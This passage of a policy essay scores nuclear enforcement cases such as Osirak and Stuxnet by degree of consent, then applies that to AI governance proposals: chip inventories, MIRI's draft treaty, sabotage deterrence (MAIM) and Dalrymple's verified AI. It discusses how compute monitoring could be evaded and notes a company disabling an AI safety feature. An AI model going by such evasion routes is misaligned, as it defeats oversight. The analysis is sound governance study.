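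Stumpf is critical of outside pressure. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, although the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and kept the money South Africa had already paid. South Africa responded by enriching the reactor's fuel itself. Stumpf thinks the cut-off pushed his country towards the bomb and deprived Washington of what little influence it had. The dates weaken his argument. He says the programme officially became military in about 1977, the year after the cut-off, but according to the IAEA's chronology, the prime minister approved a nuclear deterrent in 1974. The cut-off can hardly have caused a decision taken two years earlier, although it may have hardened it.

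### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The fuel cut-off was one government's decision, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates such decisions among exporters. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device after importing nuclear technology for supposedly peaceful purposes, and seven suppliers began meeting in London the following year. The group now has 48 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. They agree not to sell reactors, fuel or enrichment equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless all its nuclear activities are under IAEA safeguards. In 1992, after learning how Iraq had bought ordinary industrial goods for its secret programme, they added a second list of controlled exports, including lasers and machine tools.

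Buyers never accepted these rules. NPT members agreed that nuclear exports should be under safeguards, but they had no vote on the group's lists or its stricter conditions. India, which never joined the NPT, hadn't agreed even to the safeguards. Suppliers can fairly say that they don't need a customer's permission to refuse a new order. That defence is weaker when a supplier cancels an order the customer has already paid for, as the United States did to South Africa. Buyers can also object that the NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Syeda Saba Batool makes a version of this complaint in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, which calls for fairer treatment of developing countries that are vulnerable to climate change.

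The Nuclear Suppliers Group applies its rules unevenly. They are voluntary, and in 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India after 32 of the 34 members at the time had declared that the shipment would break Russia's commitments. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, even though India had tested more bombs ten years earlier and still had no intention of joining the NPT. A smaller country would probably not have got the exemption.

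But some states once restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, have since joined the group. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that many countries outside the group also follow its guidelines. A constrained party can come to consent after enforcement has begun, particularly if it gets a share in making the rules.

### Stuxnet

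Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility. Stuxnet killed no one, and the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years.

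Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's enrichment programme without authorisation from the Security Council, which had chosen sanctions. There is still a respectable case for it, because Iran was defying the Council's orders to suspend enrichment, and sabotage was much less dangerous than an air raid. A group of international lawyers convened by a NATO-backed research centre later agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

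Secrecy made the lack of consent worse. A state that doesn't know it is being punished can't dispute the charge or comply to end the punishment. Even after Iran found out about the sabotage, it had no acknowledged enforcer to negotiate with. The malware also spread to computers in other countries, whose owners had nothing to do with Iran's centrifuges. The sabotage gave Iran a reason to distrust outsiders at its nuclear sites, and in 2012 its nuclear chief suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the IAEA.

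### Scoring the cases

On each test in the table, a case gets two points if it is close to full consent, one if it is in between and none if the enforcer imposed its will. The Resolution 687 row covers the inspections and sanctions but not the 2003 invasion.

| Case | Rule accepted beforehand? | Binds the enforcer? | Who decides on a breach? | Who authorises the response? | Means | Can it leave? | Total |
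|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | Yes (2) | Partly (1) | IAEA Board (2) | Board or Security Council (2) | Access (2) | Yes, at a high cost (1) | 10 |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | Yes (2) | Partly (1) | IAEA Board (2) | Board or Security Council (2) | Access (2) | Yes, at a high cost (1) | 10 |
| Resolution 687 | Partly (1) | No (0) | Security Council (1) | Security Council (2) | All three, including destruction (0) | No (0) | 4 |
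| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Partly (1) | Partly (1) | Each supplier (0) | Each supplier (0) | Denial (1) | Yes, by finding another seller or making its own (1) | 4 |
| Stuxnet | Partly (1) | No (0) | The attackers (0) | The attackers (0) | Destruction (0) | No (0) | 1 |
| Osirak | No (0) | No (0) | Israel (0) | Israel (0) | Destruction (0) | No (0) | 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The Security Council gets a point for judging Iraq's compliance because Iraq had accepted its authority in general. It gets only one because Iraq had never agreed that the Council should judge this, and the states that had just defeated Iraq held several of its seats. Stuxnet gets a point for its rule only because the Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching. The tests also miss some things, such as how forthcoming a state was. South Africa was far more forthcoming than most, but scores the same as an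 ordinary state under safeguards.

Consent is a matter of degree and has several dimensions that don't reduce to one. Resolution 687 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have the same total for almost opposite reasons. Iraq was treated much more harshly, but under an authority it had accepted when it joined the UN. The suppliers use gentler means, but each decides for itself whom to refuse. Someone who cares most about accountability will think the Iraqi inspections are closer to consent, while someone who cares most about force will think the suppliers' refusals are.

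"Unilateral" is more than a word for enforcement one dislikes, even though consent comes in degrees and nearly every enforcer can claim a little of it, because most of the ranking doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the tests. Ordinary safeguards do at least as well as Resolution 687 and the suppliers' controls on every test, both of those do at least as well as Stuxnet, and Stuxnet does at least as well as Osirak. Only the order of Resolution 687 and the suppliers' controls is open to argument. Lawyers deal with the same kind of vagueness under Article 52, where they must judge a treaty either valid or void even though pressure comes in degrees.

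Unilateral counterproliferation can also be clearly defined as enforcement that combines self-granted authority with force or sabotage. In the suppliers' controls, Stuxnet and the Osirak strike, the enforcers judged the breach and authorised the response themselves, so all three were unilateral. But the suppliers only withheld what was theirs, while Stuxnet and the Osirak strike destroyed someone else's property, so only those two fit the definition. Meeting some of the other tests doesn't change that. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits too, even though Iraq had accepted the NPT, inspections and Resolution 687, because none of these gave the United States and Britain the right to decide on their own that the time for inspection was over.

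## Inspection and sabotage as proposed for AI

Some people who write about AI want an international inspectorate to count advanced chips and watch large data centres, with the agreement of the governments concerned. Others expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and want to make those threats orderly enough to keep the peace. Nobody has tried either approach on the scale its supporters propose, so much of the argument is about how far AI resembles nuclear technology.

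### Counting chips

Inspectors can count compute, the chips and data centres that train and run an AI system, though they can't weigh the system itself. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy work at OpenAI, thinks this makes chips much easier to monitor than nuclear technology. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he points out that nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas the most advanced chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch maker of chip-making machines, ASML.

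*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the size of a training run as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Treaty designers would rather limit those capabilities directly, but researchers understand AI safety too poorly to base a treaty on capabilities.

A detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would cover models as large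 as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025 and which took about four and five times as much computation to train as it allows.

Under the draft, governments would first have to find the chips. Owners would report what they had, and officials would check the reports against sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities, at least until engineers could build tamper-resistant devices into the chips to show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an Executive Council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China.

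The table shows how quickly different numbers of H100 chips could reach the draft's two limits if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban starts) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years |
| 1,600 | 2 hours | 1 week |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

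A large data centre could break the ban within a few hours. The IAEA typically inspects plutonium monthly, which would be useless against such a fast violation, so the draft has good reason to demand continuous monitoring. The permitted clusters of 16 chips are less worrying because a single one would need two years. But a hundred owners who pooled their clusters could do it in a week if they could train one model efficiently over ordinary internet connections. The 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford.

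Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Nuclear safeguards include nothing this intrusive. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare some of their nuclear research, but the NPT doesn't ban physics research.

### Which of the IAEA's tools would transfer

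Many people want what they call an "IAEA for AI". Krawec asked which of the agency's methods could be useful, without arguing for or against such a body. She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an equivalent of each, both for AI model development and for compute. She then considered how hard each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start.

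The best candidate among the three Krawec discusses at length is the agency's database of public information. Twice a day, software collects news stories, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts and labels them by country and facility, and analysts then remove errors. Krawec rates the feasibility of a similar database for AI as high because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. She rates voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they have to, as medium. AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, and could add audit results and incidents of misuse, but they could also stop reporting at any time.

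She gives her low rating to the inventory, the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. A data centre could easily list its chips, servers and cooling equipment, and keeping the list confidential would protect its commercial secrets, but no international body has the authority to demand such a list.

Many of the agency's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material. They transfer badly to AI because chips keep no trace of past computations comparable to the particles that uranium leaves behind, which inspectors can find.

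Krawec rates the tools for feasibility, but the feasible ones don't provide the most assurance. A public database is easy to build because nobody has to admit inspectors, but a secret project would try to stay out of it. An inventory could support something like the IAEA's material accounting. Chips are separate, countable objects, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, so none should be missing. The main obstacle to the most useful of the three tools is therefore that governments haven't agreed to it. Even with a perfect inventory, inspectors who knew where the chips were would have to find out what they were doing.

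### A new inspectorate

An AI agency doesn't have to copy the IAEA. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for alternatives in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and an international institution supplied the inspectors 5% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied them 47% of the time. Institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

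They recommend a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has experience of working with private industry. It would have three parts:

- Continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, with data that companies volunteer. This copies the worldwide network of stations that listens for nuclear tests.
- Visits to the largest facilities, both routinely and when something looks odd or a member asks.
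- Automatic challenge inspections, which unusual computing activity would trigger without any government having to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger is the most original part. It would avoid the awkwardness that discouraged the IAEA from requesting special inspections in Iraq before 1991. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections of a state with a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make the demand, but there would also be false alarms, and a state could still refuse to let inspectors in.

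They say the case for international inspectors has strong historical precedent, which seems overstated because their own figure is slightly under half. It is also unclear whether an AI treaty would resemble the large treaties in their data. If the United States and China were the only members that mattered, they might prefer to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for 13 years outside each other's missile factories.

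Any of these bodies would have trouble hiring. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also become outdated quickly. Most of the chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

### Objections to counting compute

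Critics say AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. NIPP, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a stock of missiles. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no peaceful use.

Historians of nuclear technology reply that nuclear categories were negotiated too. Gabrielle Hecht has traced how governments and mining interests argued over which materials and places counted as nuclear, and the safeguards template leaves out uranium still in mines and ore mills. The IAEA defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20% or more, though nothing special happens at that level. The drafters of the NPT even thought that some nuclear explosions were peaceful. So the lack of a natural boundary around dangerous AI doesn't prevent governments from agreeing on one. But physics made the nuclear negotiators'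 task much easier. Whatever its owner intends, natural uranium can't make a bomb until someone enriches it or irradiates it in a reactor, while a chip needs no such conversion to be used for dangerous AI.

Software is also easy to copy. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, predicts that AI will therefore spread faster than the advanced weapons of the past. Supporters of compute limits can answer that the limits apply before a dangerous model exists, when there is nothing to copy, and that running a large model for many users still takes many chips. This holds for future models but not for existing ones. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that countries might have to delete some systems and go back to weaker ones, but think this would be difficult to verify. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that went into the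 country's enrichment plants with what came out, but copying a file uses up no material, so a similar comparison cannot show that every copy of a model has been deleted.

Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they let developers do more with the same chips. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 81 times as much compute. To hold capabilities at today's level, the treaty's council would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone may own 16 chips without monitoring, and those could reach the new threshold in nine days. Scher and colleagues include the research ban largely to slow algorithmic progress, and they allow for changing the thresholds later. They concede that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. A limit on compute seems to gain some years, and how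 many depends on how well governments could restrict research on algorithms.

Inspectors could count every chip in a data centre and still miss a dangerous use that looks ordinary. They might tell training from everyday use by the pattern of activity on the chips, but a company could use an approved model to help design a weapon or a stronger model. Small devices are even harder to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that some AI agreements are verifiable, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. An inspectorate could therefore enforce a ban on unapproved training runs above a set size much better than a ban on dangerous AI.

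### Agreed facts and a short breakout time

Brundage favours an IAEA for AI, but he wrote about its limits in June 2025, during the strikes on Iran. He thinks such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran's uranium, but Israel and the United States attacked anyway.

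Brundage calls part of the problem the "last mile". Governments agreed about how much uranium Iran had enriched but not about whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. He expects the same with AI. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. Noticing that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature was slowing down an automated research project might be harder still.

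AI could also have a much shorter breakout time than the year or so that the 2015 deal gave Iran. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows and that the most dangerous work may take months. He tentatively suggests using AI auditors that could check a system as fast as it changes. Both governments would have to trust the auditor, and a formally verified system might help with that.

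Iran is good evidence for Brundage's narrower claim that an inspectorate can't by itself prevent an attack, but not for the claim that inspection is useless. Brundage thinks the 2015 deal, which included limits as well as inspectors, might have prevented the crisis if it had survived. By June 2025 the inspectors were accurately measuring a stockpile that no agreed rule capped. An AI agency would be in the same position if it could report on training runs but had no agreed ceiling to compare them with.

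### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal based on sabotage comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state were about to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and knowing this would deter any state from openly bidding for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

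The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. MAIM is instead a standing threat of preventive attack, meant to stop a danger before it arises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

A worried state would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Starting with covert interference gives the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss what would provoke them, avoid fortifying their AI projects in alarming ways, and eventually accept inspection.

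Some of the most detailed criticism is about red lines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, say that AI has no event as clear as a missile launch in a nuclear war, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks's usual example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats often work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its electricity grid.

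That reply is fair about deterrence. But vagueness also makes the two sides more likely to draw the line in different places, and that mistake would result in an attack on a nuclear power.

Rivals would also have to see each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a project that doesn't exist. Or they might watch the data centres and miss a new algorithm, as many of them did before DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025. Spying to check on a rival also closely resembles spying to steal its work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures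 would help.

It is disputed whether sabotage would succeed. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an objection he had raised with two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects depend on fragile supply chains and on enormous, hot, expensive data centres that are hard to bury. They are probably right that a determined state could do serious damage to today's AI industry. Abecassis argues that such damage would not necessarily stop AI development. He took part in war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, only more slowly. War games are weak evidence, but the history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports the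 same conclusion.

If sabotage only delays a rival, the attacker may have to threaten something worse, which could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that an uncontrolled race should be expected to escalate and that a known escalation ladder makes this less likely. Agreeing on rules is sensible if states would attack each other's projects even without MAIM, but if they wouldn't, telling them to prepare for attacks could create the danger.

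In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this argument, assuming that the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which multiply to about 25%. These are personal guesses, but they show how the argument fails, since someone could find each step more likely than not and still expect the whole to be unlikely.

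RAND researchers have instead proposed making AI projects harder to destroy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a strike. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to harden, hide and disperse their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a resilient AI industry. This might well reduce the temptation to strike first. But inspectors can't find chips that have been dispersed and hidden to survive an air raid, so the strategy would make a later treaty harder to verify.

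### How the two compare

Inspectors can detect much more than spies as long as the state cooperates. They can enter buildings, count chips and ask questions, while spies have to infer what is inside from heat, purchases and stolen messages. Threats may make even spying harder, because a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its project. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% only after the 2025 strikes. Barnett and Scher point out that relying on mutual sabotage would require security at AI companies to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign governments.

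The comparison is less one-sided on delay. Inspection delays a project only if it comes with limits, which a government must first accept. Sabotage can delay a project whose owner refuses to negotiate, though the delay might not last. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible as each side used up its methods and the other repaired its weaknesses, and Iran's recovery from Stuxnet suggests the concern is real. Sabotage also does nothing about a project that both governments think is safe. Two states that had stopped threatening each other could still rush to build superintelligence for profit, then lose control of it.

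Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threatened sabotage and low under an agreed halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under threatened sabotage and low under a halt. Both work at MIRI and favour the halt, and the ratings are their own judgements. The ratings for a halt also assume that governments have already reached the agreement, which is the hardest part. Still, the difference in the risk of war is easy to believe, because a commander who misreads a power bill may cause a war, while an inspector who makes the same mistake causes an argument.

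People disagree most about how sabotage would affect later cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They argue that states that can already see and damage each other's projects would want a safer arrangement and come to prefer inspectors to saboteurs. Barnett and Scher agree that this could happen. They suggest that if rivals allowed more monitoring and dismantled some data centres to lengthen breakout times, a system of threats would gradually turn into something close to an agreed halt.

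The nuclear cases are less encouraging. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq stayed in the NPT to learn how to deceive inspectors. Iran can now plausibly fear that whatever it tells the IAEA will help an attacker choose targets. The American and Soviet governments did sign arms control treaties while each could destroy the other, but neither had carried out its threat and both could retaliate. A threat of sabotage seems likely to help cooperation mainly before it is carried out, but the ladder depends on carrying out at least the lower steps when warnings fail.

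### Does inspection need a threat behind it?

Abecassis argues that the original MAIM proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to tell reliably when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and rough red lines, then make both more precise. That could work between states with good spies, although the early stage would be the most dangerous because everyone would be guessing.

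They also argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless someone can detect violations and stop them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disagrees, describing the race as a trust dilemma in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the others would too. On this view, the shared danger of an arms race might be enough to enforce a halt.

A little game theory shows what that requires. For one state, let R be the value of everyone holding back, T the value of racing while the others hold back, P the value of everyone racing, and S the value of holding back while the others race. If the state thinks that the others will hold back with probability p, it does better to hold back when

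*p·(R − T) > (1 − p)·(P − S)*

Suppose R is 10, T is 6, P is 2 and S is 0. The state should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that the others will too. Inspection can be enough here because it raises that confidence, p. If T is 12 instead, racing is the better choice however trustworthy the others are. If the others would catch a lone racer with probability q and punish it by an amount D, T falls to 12 − q·D, and holding back can be the better choice only if q·D is more than 2. Inspection still matters because it raises q, but it no longer works without a penalty.

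So the answer depends on whether governments think winning the race would be worse than a mutual halt. *The Manhattan Trap* may be right that they should. But Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States would give up a chance to use AI to reshape the world order, and a treaty has to survive changes of government in every important country. Some penalty is probably necessary. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security agreements, including the IAEA's, and draws lessons about both enforcement and incentives to take part.

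Since so few companies make advanced chips, a coalition that included their governments could punish a violator by cutting off its supply, much as nuclear suppliers do, instead of by sabotage. It could also reward members. Krawec suggests studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives states in good standing access to nuclear technology and training. An AI agency might offer access to data centres on similar terms. These measures would be weak against a state that already had enough chips for what it wanted to do.

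Scher and colleagues therefore include both inspection and force in their draft. Members would first use ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, an article on "Protective Actions" would allow them to disrupt an attempt to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had been blunter in Time magazine in 2023, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

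For a country that signs, such a clause is much closer to consent than MAIM is. The country would know the thresholds and the evidence procedure beforehand, and would have accepted the possible penalty. It would still have reason to worry about who decides, because the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out an attack.

The draft is meant to stop dangerous AI everywhere, however, and its designers expect the coalition to suppress development in countries that stay outside if necessary. Those countries would have accepted neither the rule nor the penalty, so an attack on one of them would be unilateral counterproliferation, however many states had signed the treaty, unless the UN Security Council had authorised it. The treaty could require a Council vote first, but any permanent member could veto the attack, and if AI breakout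 times are as short as Brundage fears, the project might be finished before the Council voted.

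## Which precedent stabilization with verified AI would resemble

Stabilization with verified AI and MIRI's draft treaty both face the problem of countries that don't join. The treaty would be enforced even on countries that never signed it. David Dalrymple has always described stabilization as an international project, but he has said much less about what would happen to governments that decline to take part.

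### What Dalrymple proposed

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that ending the acute risk period requires dangerous capabilities, and says governance has to keep them in check. The objectives must be "negotiated and agreed upon internationally", though he doesn't think this requires a world government. He wants effectively global compute thresholds, with the monitoring to enforce them. He thinks this is possible because dangerous AI seems to need a lot of hardware, which governments can control as they do other dangerous substances. The shutdown timer would let people change course periodically. The whole process should come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, meaning a change that leaves nobody worse off.

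These commitments are much closer to the IAEA than to the bombing of Osirak. But an international agreement on objectives need not include everyone who has to obey. In his 2022 draft, davidad wanted a method that would appeal to an "implementation-adequate coalition", roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter most to AI. A "founding coalition" might set the time limit, and a weighted majority might approve the deployment. A minority could lose every vote, and countries without important AI projects might never get one. The compute thresholds would still have to apply to both groups to be effectively global.

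Under Dalrymple's timetable, which Kolly and Segerie published in 2023, AI companies would commit themselves first, by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. He acknowledged that anyone imposing the architecture would have to say who gets bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or even future generations, and how much weight each would have, questions the plan leaves open.

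Among the stakeholders who do take part, Dalrymple would settle disagreements by Nash bargaining, which chooses the outcome that maximises

*(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × …*

Here u is what each party gets and d is what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose two parties are dividing ten units of benefit. Dalrymple would calculate d as if a lottery put one of them in charge, which is worth five units to each, so they split the benefit equally. Now suppose one party could deploy the system anyway, giving it six units and the other none. The same formula then gives the first party eight units and the second two. A coalition that could go ahead without the outsiders would therefore have a strong bargaining position, even if it sincerely wanted their agreement.

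A commenter on Dalrymple's list pointed out that, under the lottery, a few fanatics who wanted an AI to torture everyone else could extract huge concessions, because nobody could risk letting them win.

Dalrymple has since given up on the political half of the plan, which assumed that everyone with enough compute to be dangerous would follow his method or an equivalent. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he no longer thinks this is politically feasible. He now hopes that many well-behaved AI systems will use proofs to establish mutual trust and form a defensive coalition against rogue ones. Anyone who still wanted to restrain others with verified AI would have to decide whose agreement to get first.

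### Three ways to deploy the same system

Imagine that engineers have built a verified AI that can detect when someone is training a forbidden model and can stop them.

A treaty body might install a verified AI system in data centres whose owners and governments had agreed to it. The system would monitor the chips and report any training run above the limit to a board of member states. The board would then decide what to do, or refer the case to the UN Security Council.

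A coalition might instead agree on limits among its own members, deploy the system and then apply the limits to everyone else. It could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, or disable their data centres with or without the Security Council's approval.

Or a single state or company could use the system as soon as it worked, without asking anybody.

The table scores the six tests in the same way as for the nuclear cases, with more points for fuller consent. The scores are for the constrained party, so the coalition's three rows show how it treats outsiders. The last column gives the closest nuclear precedent and its score.

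| Deployment | Rule accepted beforehand? | Binds the enforcer? | Who decides on a breach? | Who authorises the response? | Means | Can it leave? | Total | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body monitors consenting facilities | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | Treaty body (2) | Treaty body or Security Council (2) | Access (2) | Yes, at a high cost (1) | 11 | Ordinary safeguards (10) |
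| Coalition disables outsiders' projects with Security Council approval | Partly (1) | Partly (1) | Security Council (1) | Security Council (2) | Destruction (0) | No (0) | 5 | Resolution 687 (4) |
| Coalition refuses to sell outsiders chips | No (0) | Partly (1) | The coalition (0) | The coalition (0) | Denial (1) | Yes, by finding another seller or making its own (1) | 3 | Nuclear Suppliers Group (4) |
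| Coalition disables outsiders' projects on its own authority | No (0) | Partly (1) | The coalition (0) | The coalition (0) | Destruction (0) | No (0) | 1 | Osirak (0) |
| One state or company acts alone | No (0) | No (0) | The enforcer (0) | The enforcer (0) | Destruction (0) | No (0) | 0 | Osirak (0) |

The treaty body scores one point higher than ordinary safeguards only on the assumption that the leading AI states would accept the same monitors as everyone else. If they exempted their military projects, much as the NPT exempts the arsenals of five states, the scores would be equal. The coalition gets a point for binding itself because its members would obey the compute limits. It gets only one because they would also control the one powerful system that nobody else could have.

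Withdrawal would be harder to allow than it is under the NPT, because a state could give three months' notice, remove the monitors and train a forbidden model within hours. The treaty's designers would be tempted to ban withdrawal, or to disable the chips of any state that left. Either would make the treaty safer but would bind every later government to terms it never agreed to.

A larger coalition doesn't change the scores, but it helps by leaving fewer outsiders and including more members with a selfish reason to keep the rule reasonable.

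Dalrymple's original plan would therefore resemble safeguards for the countries that took part. For the others it would resemble supplier controls, as long as the coalition only withheld chips. But withholding chips doesn't remove the ones a country already has. To make the thresholds effectively global, the coalition would have to persuade that country, get the Security Council to act, or attack on its own authority. Vetoes would rule out Council action against the United States, China or Russia, and probably against their close allies.

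### The argument for acting alone

Someone with a working system might think that all this negotiation would take too long. The argument for acting alone goes like this:

1. Unrestrained AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Governments won't agree on limits in time.
3. Verified AI can stop everyone else safely.
4. So whoever has it first should use it.

This is close to Begin's case for bombing Osirak, except that it relies on a proof instead of a precise air raid. Yudkowsky would add that milder measures aren't enough. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that anything powerful enough to stop every other project can't be safe merely because it is weak. Critch agrees, but sees this as a reason for no single group to try to stop every other project.

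Critch and Dalrymple both accept that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but estimates of its likelihood are unstable. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple's own estimate fell from seventy-something per cent in 2022 to under 5% in July 2026. In January 2026 he told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that the risk was 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. He may have been right in 2022 and wrong now, and even a 5% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. But if a working system had existed in 2022 and he had used it, he would have coerced the whole world based on an estimate he later abandoned.

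The second premise, that agreement won't come in time, has become more plausible. Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis contains a simple model of when two rivals would agree to use only verified AI until the acute risk period was over. The agreement would cost them money in the meantime. The fraction of AI's total value that they would keep is

*α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ)*

where T is the length of the period in years, α₀ is the share of AI's normal profits that they could still earn during it, and γ discounts each later year. The thesis takes a period of ten years, a share of 16.9% and an interest rate of 5.33%, which makes α about 66%.

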